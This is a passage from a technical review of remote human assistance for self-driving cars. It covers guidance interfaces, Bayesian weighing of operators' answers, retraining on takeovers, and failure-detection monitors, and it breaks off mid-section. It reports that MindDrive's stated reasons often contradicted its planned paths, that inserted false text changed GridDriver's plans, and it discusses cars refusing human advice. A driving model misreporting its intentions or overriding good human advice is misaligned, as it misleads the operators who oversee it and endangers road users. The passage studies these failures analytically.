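Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed a touchscreen interface for guiding self-driving cars remotely and tested it with 14 experienced remote operators. A bar at the top shows the road rules in force, what lies ahead, and whether the car, a remote assistant or a remote driver has control. Below the bar, operators see a menu of commands that fit the problem, such as "bypass from left", and a view of the scene built from the car's sensors. They can also draw a path or attach information to an object.

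The menu works only if the car correctly identifies why it is stuck, which Tener and Lanir assume it usually will. That assumption is reasonable when a branch blocks the road. But a car that has misinterpreted the traffic around a school bus will offer commands for the wrong problem, and the reviewer has to see the interaction model's output as well as the camera images to notice the error.

| What the screen shows | At the bus | Can a person judge it in seconds? |
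|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Boxes marked "bus", "car", "pedestrian" | Yes for a wrong label; a missing object is harder to notice |
| Inferred intentions | "Bus: loading, 0.8" | Yes if there is a visible cue, such as an open door; otherwise the person may have to rewind |
| Predicted paths | Several possible lines for each vehicle | Only gross errors |
| Proposed plan | A line round the bus, with a speed | Yes for the line; timing and gaps are hard to judge on a screen |
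| Reason for the plan | "Waiting because the bus is loading" | Quick to read, but slow to verify |

The values in the last column are estimates based on what each check involves, not measurements. They suggest showing the one doubtful intention and the plan that depends on it, and leaving out most of the rest. In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) ran a language-based driving model on a research car without letting it steer. They reached a similar view about passengers, finding that frequent explanations and too many icons were overwhelming.

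The stated reason is the easiest item to read but the least reliable. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) compared what driving models stated in words with the paths they planned. For one model, MindDrive, the two disagreed in 83.5% of simulated frames. In one run, it reported a slow or moderate speed while planning to accelerate, and then hit a pedestrian. When words and path conflicted on recorded drives, the words were wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%, judged against an expert's driving. A reviewer who approved MindDrive's statement would often have approved something the car was not about to do.

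A car's explanation can also be wrong about other road users. GridDriver's main statement was correct in 87% of the frames a reviewer checked, but in one failure it attributed the car's slowing to a moving vehicle when the surrounding cars were parked. A screen should therefore draw the planned path over the camera image beside any stated reason, so the reviewer can compare them.

### Correcting one scene

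The shallowest kind of correction changes what the software treats as true about the current scene, and it stops applying once the car drives on. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the person and the car as each sensing, planning and acting, and distinguishes kinds of help by how the car's software processes the input. If the person tells the car "Children are boarding", that information enters at the sensing stage, and the car's own planner works out what to do. If the person draws a path instead, it enters at the planning stage and doesn't correct the car's misreading of the bus, so the next plan may repeat the mistake.

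Drawing a path is still the simplest way to correct the car when a person knows where it should go and explaining why would take too long. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways of doing this at road works. Staff can click a series of points, and the software rejects any point that would bend the path too sharply for a car. They can also draw a line by dragging the mouse. This is quick, but the car starts to follow the line as soon as they release the button, so they have no chance to correct a slip of the hand first.

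*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a remote operator loosen the planner's constraints. In simulation, the operator could permit paths outside the car's normal operating limits without changes to the existing driving software. At the bus, this might mean allowing the car to cross a solid line. The planner still chooses the path, but it relies on the operator's judgement that the exception is safe.

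When a person's answer adds a fact to the car's model, the main risk is that the fact goes out of date before the car acts on it. Engineers can therefore set a different lifetime for each fact. "This road is closed" can stay in the model for hours, while "nobody is boarding" should expire after a second or two, or as soon as the sensors detect movement near the door.

Correcting a car in ordinary speech would be quicker than drawing, and some recent models accept it. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that passengers' instructions measurably changed the path a model planned, and that the effect depended on how clearly people phrased them.

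Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from a larger test in *doPlan*. They asked licensed drivers to watch recorded trips and write what they would have told a taxi driver. They then gave four driving models the matching instruction, an unrelated one, one that asked for different behaviour in the same scene, or none. The planned paths were about as close to the recorded ones with the matching instruction as with the wrong ones. Alpamayo 2.0's average error rose from 1.45 metres with no instruction to 1.83 metres with the matching one.

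Roy and colleagues compared the paths over five seconds. Most of the requested manoeuvres came long after that, so an unchanged path was often correct. But the results were little better for turns that began within the five seconds. Alpamayo 2.0's path ended on the requested side 49.3% of the time with the instruction and 48.0% without it. Giving language more weight changed the paths more but didn't reliably turn them the right way.

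A model that responds to words may also respond to false ones. Winter and colleagues edited the sentence that GridDriver produces before it plans. Inserting a warning about a pedestrian reduced the distance it planned to travel in the next three seconds by about half a metre, whether or not a pedestrian was there. Inserting "Road ahead is free" increased that distance by 0.64 metres when the road was free and by 0.55 metres when it was blocked. A remote assistant who mistakenly says the road is clear could have the same effect.

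Zhang and colleagues built a model whose planned path follows its stated decision much more closely than MindDrive's does. The model chooses to stop, slow, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target such as a stopping distance. For each training scene, they supplied a path for every permissible decision as well as the one the expert took, so the planner could not succeed by ignoring the decision. When they forced a different decision on the model, its planned path complied in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. But the simulated car's actual motion differed from the stated decision in 52% of frames, because the car kept replanning. An edited decision therefore has to persist from one plan to the next to correct the car's behaviour. Because the model follows decisions so closely, it is also more important to know how often the person is right.

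### Weighing one answer about the bus

A deeper correction changes the car's belief about what the bus driver is doing. Suppose the interaction model gives a probability of 0.8 that the bus is loading. The car asks a person, who answers "no". If people get this question wrong with probability e, whichever answer is correct, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the bus is loading:

P(loading | "no") = 0.8e / [0.8e + 0.2(1 − e)]

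For a person who errs 2% of the time, this is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196), or about 0.075. For one who errs 10% of the time, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

Either answer makes it more likely than not that the bus is parked, but the car should still wait. Suppose a needless wait has a penalty of 1 and a wrongful pass has a penalty of 100. If b is the probability that the bus is loading, the expected penalty is 100b for passing and 1 − b for waiting. Waiting has the lower expected penalty whenever b is above 1/101, or about 1%.

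| Person's error rate | Probability of loading after "no" | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.075 | 7.5 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 31 | 0.69 |

A single "no" would justify passing only if the person were wrong less than once in 401 answers. This result doesn't depend much on the model's estimate of 0.8. If the software started from even odds instead, a "no" from the more reliable person would still leave a 2% chance that the bus is loading, twice the limit.

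A car that treats the answer as evidence therefore gains nothing from this question, because even a "no" is too weak to justify passing. It should ask something that people get wrong less often, such as whether they can see the whole door and whether it is shut, or it should ask a second person. Two "no" answers at a 2% error rate bring the probability down to 0.0017, which is low enough for the car to pass, provided the two people make their mistakes independently. A passenger on the kerb side and a remote assistant might make nearly independent mistakes, but two assistants looking through the same blocked camera would not.

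The formula also assumes that people are as likely to miss a child who is there as to report one who isn't. Someone with a poor view is more likely to miss a child, so a "no" is probably weaker evidence than you would expect from the overall error rate.

A car that treats the answer as a command acts as though e were zero. It passes the bus and, by its own figures, accepts an expected loss of 7.5 to avoid one of 0.92. Obeying works better when the person gives the opposite answer, because the worst result is a needless wait. Suppose an interaction model misled by footage of delivery vans puts the probability of loading at only 0.001, and a person who errs 10% of the time reports that children are boarding. The probability rises to 0.009, just under the limit, so a car that weighs the report as evidence drives past the children despite the warning.

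When a wrongful pass is this much worse than waiting, the software should obey an answer that calls for caution but weigh one that permits the car to go. The difference is smaller if the waiting car is blocking an ambulance, because waiting then does much more harm. At a probability of 0.075, passing becomes the better choice once a wrongful pass is less than about 12 times as bad as waiting.

### When none of the car's explanations fits

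The calculation assumes that the bus is either loading or parked. But the bus may have broken down, with its driver standing in the road and waving cars through. Bayes' rule would still divide all the probability between loading and parked, and might give one of them a high probability.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a way for a robot to detect such a misfit from how people move. They used a common model in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how good the action looks given the person's supposed goal. When β is large, the model predicts that people will take the best action nearly every time. When β is 0, it gives every action the same probability. Fisac and colleagues treated β as the robot's confidence in its model and updated it by Bayes' rule after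 every observed movement, whereas earlier researchers had usually fixed it in advance and treated it as a measure of the person's rationality.

Suppose a driver in the next lane can either slow down to leave a gap or keep going, and the interaction model scores slowing as one unit better. If the software starts with equal weight on two values of β, 3 and 0, it predicts that the driver will slow with probability 0.73. Suppose the driver keeps going instead. That action had a probability of 0.05 under β = 3 and 0.5 under β = 0, so the weight on β = 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The probability that the driver will slow at the next moment drops to 0.54. After one unexpected action, the prediction is close to even, and the planner has to leave room for both possibilities.

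The method can also track the person's goal, so that the robot estimates both which known goal fits best and whether any of them fits at all. Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking across a room and replayed the walks to a simulated drone that had to fly past them. When the walkers stepped round a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the drone that updated its confidence kept a safer distance and reached its goal sooner than drones with a fixed high or low confidence. When walkers headed for a destination it did not know about, it kept a similar distance and arrived several seconds earlier. Updating confidence did not worsen the drone's performance when its model was complete.

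A sudden drop in β would be a sensible trigger for a query, and Fisac and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to re-estimate the model. But they assumed that the walkers ignored the drone, whereas drivers react to the car beside them, and those reactions are much of what an interaction model has to predict. The method would also miss the delivery-van mistake. The faulty model predicts that traffic will stream past the bus, so β would stay high when it does.

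Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the same idea to people's corrections. People pushed a robot arm carrying a cup to change how it moved. From each push, the robot learned how much the person cared about features it knew, such as the cup's height above the table. If someone pushes to keep the cup upright but the robot has no feature for tilt, an ordinary learning method attributes the push to height and changes how the robot handles height, which the person never complained about.

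To avoid this, the software works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. If the person pushed much harder than that, part of the push was probably meant to correct something else, and the robot learns less from it, or nothing. In a study with 12 people, this method brought the robot significantly closer to the intended behaviour when it lacked the relevant feature, and participants reported less unwanted learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly.

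Something similar could happen at the bus if an assistant draws a wide path round it because a ball has rolled underneath and a child may follow. A model that does not represent runaway balls might learn that every parked bus needs an extra metre of clearance. The car should follow the path this time, but its general rules should not change until an engineer has reviewed the correction. How far to obey a correction and how far to learn from it are separate decisions. A correction that the model cannot explain may be the most valuable one to obey, because the person is using information the car lacks.

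The detection sometimes fails. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to steer the cup away from their own bodies, some of the routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and the software inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. A very flexible model, such as a large driving network, makes this problem worse because it can fit almost any single correction, so it takes many varied corrections to expose the misfit.

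### Retraining every car

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the correction still affects the model after the scene ends. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a driving model on 11,162 takeovers from cars on Chinese city streets. Each record covered 30 seconds before and after a driver or safety tester intervened. Some of these people intervened too late, and others interrupted a good manoeuvre.

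Training the model to imitate whatever the drivers did raised its success rate in reconstructed traffic scenes from 70.9% to 75.3%, but success fell from 40.8% to 38.8% in the scenes most like the one with the bus, where the car had to get round an obstacle while traffic came the other way. Ren and colleagues then filtered the corrections. They generated alternatives by moving each driver's response up to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the car's own plans, and trained a second network to score them. An alternative replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher. This raised overall success to 81.6% and success in the obstacle scenes to 51.0%. A looser rule that replaced more than twice as many recorded paths did slightly worse.

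These gains are more in how the car chooses a path than in its model of other road users. Ren and colleagues retrained only the parts of the network that propose and select paths, and left its motion prediction unchanged. The other vehicles in their tests followed recorded tracks and could not respond to the car. A model retrained in this way might learn to stay back behind buses without getting better at distinguishing a loading bus from a parked one.

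Retraining can also spread one person's mistake. A wrong "no" at the bus normally affects one car for a few seconds, but once it enters the training data, it can affect every car that receives the update, which Ren and colleagues suggest sending over the air. The risk is greatest in rare scenes, which have few correct examples to outweigh a bad one. If a fleet has 50 reviewed school-bus scenes and reviewers err 2% of the time, about one label will be wrong.

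Mistakes that many assistants share do more damage than scattered ones. If the cameras can't see the bus door, many assistants will give the same wrong answer in the same kind of scene, and each new example will make the model more confident in that answer. Unlike the assistant, engineers can see what happened next and check an answer against it before training on it. Footage from ten seconds later may show children coming round the front of the bus, for example. Engineers can also record which corrections went into each version of the model, so that they can remove a bad one later.

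### Who has the last word

Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's advice, which guards against answers that are outdated or wrong. If a child steps out after the assistant has sent "clear", only the car can react in time.

The objection to letting the car reject a person's answer is that the car asked because its model was in doubt, and it may now be using the same model to judge the answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised this after Waymo's cars stopped in intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculated that staff may have been able to reach the cars but had nothing to recommend that the cars would accept. He calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in the film *2001* that refuses an astronaut's order. Waymo blamed a backlog of requests for confirmation, so the case does not show that any car refused good advice.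 But a car that is allowed to refuse advice could refuse good advice, and then block a road that a person can see is clear.

Some designs let the person override the car's refusal. Tener and Lanir keep a steering wheel and pedals at the assistant's desk, although driving from there is again subject to network delay, and the assistant can't feel how the car is moving. Shi and colleagues describe a more limited power called remote intervention, which lets a person override the system by allowing the car to continue or ordering it to stop safely, but not by steering it.

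The car should refuse to act on the assistant's answer if it has new information, such as an object its sensors detect on the drawn path or a bus door that has opened since the assistant's image was taken. Refusing is harder to justify if the car's only reason is the estimate that made it ask. At the bus it should still wait, because the consequences of a wrongful pass are so serious that a single "no" from an assistant who could be mistaken isn't enough when the car started at even odds.

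At a row of cones, the same answer might be enough. Suppose the car estimates a probability of 0.8 that the cones close its lane, and wrongly driving on is only five times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go if the probability falls below one in six. A "no" from a person who errs 2% of the time lowers the probability to 0.075, so the car should accept the advice and go. If the person errs 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.31, and the car should wait. A single rule about whether the person or the car makes the final decision would get some of these cases wrong. Whatever the rule, a car that refuses advice should show the assistant why, so that the assistant can look again or find someone with a better view.

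## Tests of whether uncertainty warns of failure

An uncertainty score can prompt a useful query only if it crosses the alarm threshold before the car fails. Researchers test this by running a detector on simulated or recorded drives that include failures and checking whether an alarm came first. No human responds to the alarms. The hit rate is the share of failures preceded by an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free stretches in which the detector raised one. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a failure, and it depends on how common failures are as well as on the detector.

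### Crashes in a simulator

Much of this work uses the Udacity simulator, in which a small network steers a car round a track from camera images. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) trained two such networks on 24,496 images, one to output a steering angle and the other to choose among 200 narrow ranges of angle. They ran each new image through the networks 128 times with dropout to estimate uncertainty. They also marked 200 images by hand as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the chosen angle would take the car off the road within about three seconds. The chance that an unsafe image got a higher uncertainty score than a safe one was 0.64 for the first network and 0.77 for the second, using mutual information as the score. Guessing would give 0.5.

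Michelmore and colleagues then let the car drive at about 24 km/h until it crashed. Mutual information gave its clearest warning three seconds before a crash, with a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. In the first five crashes, the score first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. Some of those early crossings may be due to chance, since a detector that goes off in more than a quarter of uneventful moments will often go off shortly before a crash anyway. They also chose the threshold using the same recordings they scored, which tends to make the results look better.

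*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, a reconstruction detector that monitors only the camera image, not the driving network. The researchers trained its autoencoder on sunny drives and set the threshold to allow false alarms in about 5% of normal driving. They then tested three driving networks on three tracks in changing rain, snow, fog and darkness. They defined a failure as a collision or leaving the road, and counted an alarm only if it came more than four seconds before the failure.

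The best version of the detector caught 77% of the 526 failures. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% in normal conditions and 12% in the altered ones, where only 28% of its alarms preceded a failure. It did almost as well six seconds before a failure as it did closer to one, but the paper warns against reading much into this, because the weather on these tracks worsened gradually and the images were often odd long before a failure.

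Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle with dropout and ensembles on 265 failures in which a simulated car left the road at about 48 km/h. The failures happened in severe weather or darkness, in milder weather, or in sunshine with networks the researchers had deliberately made faulty. They set the thresholds for an expected false-alarm rate in normal driving of 0.1% for the ensembles and 1% for SelfOracle and dropout. Each cell below gives the hit rate, then the precision, both averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before failure.

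| Detector | Severe weather or darkness | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 42% | 89%, 91% | 92%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 90%, 91% | 93%, 98% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96%, 22% | 83%, 26% | 95%, 63% |
| SelfOracle | 95%, 72% | 84%, 44% | 57%, 65% |

The small ensemble was also the fastest, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for dropout. Its overall hit rate fell from 100% one second ahead to 84% three seconds ahead. In the milder weather, its hit rate three seconds ahead was 70%.

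These results are the best of any study here but are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues picked the configurations and thresholds that did best on the same failures they report. They also scored images from simulations recorded for earlier research, so the networks in the ensemble were not driving the car. A car that is about to leave the road has often begun to drift, which makes its view unusual. The ensemble may have been detecting the drift, which is easier than detecting a bad decision before the car acts on it.

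### Failures on real roads

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool used about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads. They trained a camera-based model to predict speed and steering, and counted a failure whenever its predictions differed from the human driver's actions by more than a set amount. The loosest definition allowed differences of up to 10 degrees at the steering wheel and 5 km/h. They then trained a second network to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

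The study reported how much safer driving became when a person took over in the scenes the second network ranked as riskiest, rather than hit and false-alarm rates. With the person driving a quarter of the time, the gain over giving the person control at regular intervals was 154% under the loosest definition of failure and 19% under the strictest. The second network also did better than dropout uncertainty, which suggests that a detector trained on a model's errors can predict failure better than a general measure of uncertainty.

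But differing from a human driver is a poor definition of failure. The model's failures were more likely at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the driver was going. If it predicts going straight and the driver turns left, it has not driven badly, and no remote assistant could have improved its plan.

Disengagements, in which the automated driving system or the safety driver ends automated driving, are closer to the failures that matter to a fleet operator. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes a network trained on three months of disengagements from BMW research vehicles. The network used only the car's motion and the number of objects detected around the car, and gave warnings up to seven seconds ahead. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) added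 camera images.

Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, reports that the combined system predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 20%. Accuracy counts both the failures the system caught and the uneventful stretches it correctly did not flag. If the test contained equal numbers of each, 85% accuracy would mean the system caught about 90% of failures. The data came from 14 hours of driving with about 2,500 interventions, or one every 20 seconds, so failures were far more common than on an ordinary trip.

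A detector that learns from past disengagements can also miss new kinds of problem. According to a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021), the system can recognise only kinds of situation that it has seen before. It might learn to predict failures at blocked lanes after a few hundred of them, but it would have no earlier example to match the first stopped school bus with washed-out lamps. The labels can also be wrong, because a needless takeover by the safety driver is recorded as a failure and a mistake the driver doesn't notice is recorded as a success.

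### Newer driving models

If the car's motion and a count of nearby objects can predict disengagements, as Kuhn and colleagues' work suggests, a monitor that reads a planner's internal activity may succeed only because that activity reflects the car's speed. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore tests whether internal activity improves the prediction of failures when the monitor already has the car's motion and planned path. The simulator studies compared uncertainty scores with one another and with image-based detectors, but did not show that the scores beat a simple rule such as sounding an alarm on sharp bends.

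The same paper cites Wiederer and colleagues, who argue that a detector for trajectory prediction should look for errors that matter to the planner. A one-metre error in the predicted path of a car three lanes away doesn't change the self-driving car's plan, but the same error for a car merging just ahead could cause a crash. A test that counts both as failures rewards a detector for catching the harmless error.

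Chen and colleagues' car, which uses a language model, caught fewer unknown objects when they were of new types. *Drive the Thoughts* compares the model's planned path with its written reasons, which could expose an error even when the model is confident. The comparison would miss the error at the bus, though, if the model wrote "the bus is parked" and then planned to pass it, because the plan would match the reason. Hit and false-alarm rates for predicting driving failures are still scarce for these newer systems, so the simulator results above remain the most detailed evidence.

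### Why most alarms would be false

In SelfOracle's tests under altered conditions, about 6% of the scored stretches of driving came before a failure. Failures should be much rarer in a working fleet, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 needs a person's help, and a detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million scenes include 100 that need help, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are needed, or 0.94%. The general rule is

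odds after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds of failure start at 1 to 9,999, and an alarm multiplies them by 95, raising them to about 1 to 105. If each scene lasts three seconds, the car would raise a false alarm about every five minutes and a useful one about every nine hours.

Rates measured in the simulator give similar or worse results at the same frequency of trouble:

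| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Useful alarms per million scenes | False alarms per million scenes | Share of alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| SelfOracle, looser threshold | 77% | 4.6% | 77 | 45,995 | 0.17% |
| SelfOracle, stricter threshold | 56% | 0.2% | 56 | 2,000 | 2.7% |
| Michelmore and colleagues | 73% | 28% | 73 | 279,972 | 0.03% |

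The SelfOracle rows are rough estimates because they combine its hit rate in bad weather with its false-alarm rate in normal driving. They still show that a lower false-alarm rate can matter more than a higher hit rate. The stricter threshold misses 21 more of the 100 scenes that need help, but it avoids about 44,000 false alarms.

Whether a car should ask for help after an alarm that is right 1% of the time depends on how bad an error is compared with a delay. Under the rule for asking, the car should send a query when q − h > c/L, and after an alarm from the hypothetical detector, q is 0.0094. With the earlier values of 10 for a delay and 1,000 for an error, c/L is 0.01, so asking is not worthwhile even if the person is never wrong (h = 0). If the value for an error is 10,000, c/L falls to 0.001, and asking is worthwhile as long as h is below 0.0084. A car might reasonably ask after a weak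 alarm if there may be a child in the road, but not if the only risk is a scratched bumper.

At a hit rate of 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be needed. A second detector with the same rates, run only after the first has sounded, would leave about 90 useful alarms and 100 false ones. These figures hold only if the two detectors make mistakes independently, and two detectors that use the same camera would probably both react to fog.

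The car can also take account of where it is. If 1 in 100 scenes outside a school at the end of the day needs help, and the alarm still catches 95% of those scenes and goes off in 1% of the others, 49% of its alarms are useful. Engineers could therefore let the car ask more readily there than on an empty highway.

### Odd pictures and odd behaviour

SelfOracle's false-alarm rate more than doubled in altered weather. The detector was reacting to unfamiliar conditions in which the car kept driving safely. Snow on a quiet street, for example, changes almost every part of the image, but the car may only need to slow down a little.

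An unfamiliar situation can be dangerous yet look ordinary, because the objects in it are familiar and only their behaviour or meaning has changed. In the bus example, the danger is that the passing drivers are breaking the law. Other examples are a police officer waving traffic through a red light and a freeway work zone where cones direct cars across a solid line.

Grewal and colleagues found that SelfOracle caught 95% of failures in severe weather but 57% when the car's network was faulty and the weather was sunny. It caught 41% three seconds ahead. The small ensemble caught more than 90% of failures on average in the same faulty cars, so a score from networks trained to drive reflected something that the image's appearance did not.

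SelfOracle's weakness comes partly from its score, which averages the reconstruction error over all the pixels. The driving networks in its tests used images of 200 by 66 pixels, so a warning lamp four pixels wide and four high takes up about 0.1% of the picture. Failing to reconstruct the lamp hardly changes the average, whereas light snow affects pixels across the whole image.

A single image also shows no motion, and much odd behaviour is visible only over time. One version of SelfOracle predicted each frame from the preceding ones. It ranked dangerous stretches above safe ones about as well as the best single-image version did, but with the threshold set from normal driving it caught only 10% of failures. It still scored pixels, so another car's failure to yield would have had little effect on the score unless that car filled much of the image.

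*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) provides a more encouraging example. Hoel, Wolff and Laine trained an ensemble of ten networks to drive a simulated truck on a one-way highway where other vehicles travelled at 15 to 35 metres per second. Each network received positions and speeds instead of images, and estimated the value of every action open to the truck. For each action, they measured the spread of the ten estimates relative to their average. This ratio settled at around 0.01 in familiar traffic, so they set the uncertainty threshold at 0.02.

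They then placed a stationary vehicle 300 metres ahead. As soon as it came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, the disagreement passed the threshold and the truck braked hard enough to stop in time. When controlled by a single network trained without an uncertainty estimate, the truck braked too late and hit the vehicle. In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second in the next lane. The ensemble's disagreement was above 0.025 for changing lanes but about 0.015 for staying in its lane and braking gently, so the truck waited until the car had passed. Under the single network, the truck pulled out and caused a collision.

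Scoring each action separately is useful because it shows which choice is in doubt, and a car could turn that into a question for a person. But these were individual demonstrations, so they give no hit or false-alarm rate. The inputs were also plainly novel, since speeds of 0 and 55 both lie outside the training range. At the bus, every speed and position is within the normal range, and the input list does not include the flashing lamps.

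### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Confident errors like the delivery-van mistake, which raise no alarm, are common in tests on photographs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. With scores based on the networks' output, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed as familiar on average. At the same setting, every detector built on a network trained with labels accepted most of the images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer collection of unfamiliar images.

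People want to know whether an image came from somewhere new, but Li and colleagues argue that the detectors measure something else. Distance detectors measure how unusual the network's features are, and output scores measure uncertainty about which familiar label to apply. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them almost the same features, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.54, close to guessing. Networks also made the opposite error and gave uncertain outputs for familiar photographs that contained several objects.

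One objection to ensembles is that, with unlimited familiar data, every plausible model would converge on the same answer and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even though unfamiliar things would still exist. In a small test with three classes, the epistemic score became less reliable for detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grew. By this reasoning, a fleet could lose its warning signal as it records more ordinary traffic.

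The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Adding an "unfamiliar" category helped only with objects that resembled the examples supplied for it. Training a network to be unsure about odd images improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A car trained this way might be better at noticing snow but drive worse in it.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised the detection score from 0.33, worse than guessing, to 0.91. Some reported detector failures may therefore be due to errors in the benchmark. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument and does not dispute the gap they describe.

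Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already argued, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. They showed that ranking monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs can fail to identify the best one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies their idea to landing aircraft by camera, explains that a network may handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs did worse at finding failures.

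Predicting errors suits a car deciding whether to ask, because the rule for asking depends on the chance of an error, not on how unfamiliar the situation is. Corbière trained a second network to estimate the probability that the first network had assigned to the correct answer. This estimate predicted errors better than standard uncertainty measures did, both in classifying images and in labelling them pixel by pixel. Hecker and colleagues' second network does much the same for driving.

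However, a detector trained on errors needs examples of them, and a fleet has plenty of examples of common errors but almost no examples of the rare ones for which it most needs a warning. Similarly, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled unfamiliar data tend to outperform others but require complete and accurate labels.

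Another possibility, proposed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), is to discard a prediction when the internal features that the network normally relies on are absent. This could catch a confident but unfounded output from an image that looks valid. It would probably not catch the delivery-van mistake, because the passing traffic that the model relies on is present. An engineer who inspected the features in advance might notice this reliance on traffic, and noticing it early would be more useful than an alarm.

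Vision-language models can name what is strange in an image by comparing it with words for things outside the familiar categories. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* found that the size and choice of the word list mattered most. For four of the eight models, the best detector also examined patches of the image, which might help it detect a small lamp. But a list of objects would not cover odd behaviour unless someone had thought to add entries such as "cars illegally passing a bus".

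Li and colleagues argue persuasively that an uncertainty score cannot establish that a scene is familiar. Their case against using the score to predict errors is weaker, because Grewal and colleagues predicted errors well with ensembles, at least in a simulator. A car can treat disagreement among an ensemble's models as one reason to ask for help, but it should not treat agreement as evidence that the scene is safe.

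### The limits of simulated and recorded failures

The networks in the Udacity tests had to stay in lane on a test track, and they failed by leaving the road or colliding. They did not have to judge whether another driver would yield, so even a perfect hit rate would not be direct evidence about the interaction model. Hoel and colleagues' truck did meet other vehicles, but a standard traffic program controlled them. Simulated drivers can behave only in ways written into the program, which leaves out much of the behaviour that would surprise a car on a real street.

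Recordings contain real behaviour, but when a safety driver takes over, they can't show whether the car would have coped if the driver had waited another second. They also can't show how traffic would have responded if the car had acted on an alarm, for example by braking. The driver behind might have braked too, or run into the car.

Rare failures also need very large tests. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent scenes, its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,500 would therefore take about 31,500 scenes with no false alarms. At its stricter setting, the version of SelfOracle that predicted frames raised none in 23,728 stretches of normal driving, but it caught only 3.5% of failures. Neighbouring stretches of the same track are also far from independent.

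Hit rates are even harder to establish. If 1 scene in 10,000 needs help, researchers must collect about a million scenes to find 100 that do. If the car flagged 95 of them, its true hit rate could still be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If 1 in 100 of the scenes that need help involves a stopped school bus, the million scenes would include only about one example.

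## Simulation experiments in which the car asks and learns from the answer

Nobody responded to the alarms in the detector tests. In the experiments below, a person or a program temporarily takes over the simulated car, and in most of them the software then retrains the driving model on what the helper did. These experiments can show whether help improves the driving and how much help that takes. The results depend heavily on who or what the helper is, and in several of the best-known experiments it is a program.

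### Why copying an expert is not enough

Most of these experiments use imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert driver from recordings. Good drivers keep to the middle of the lane, so the recordings have few examples of returning there from the edge, and one small error by the model makes another more likely.

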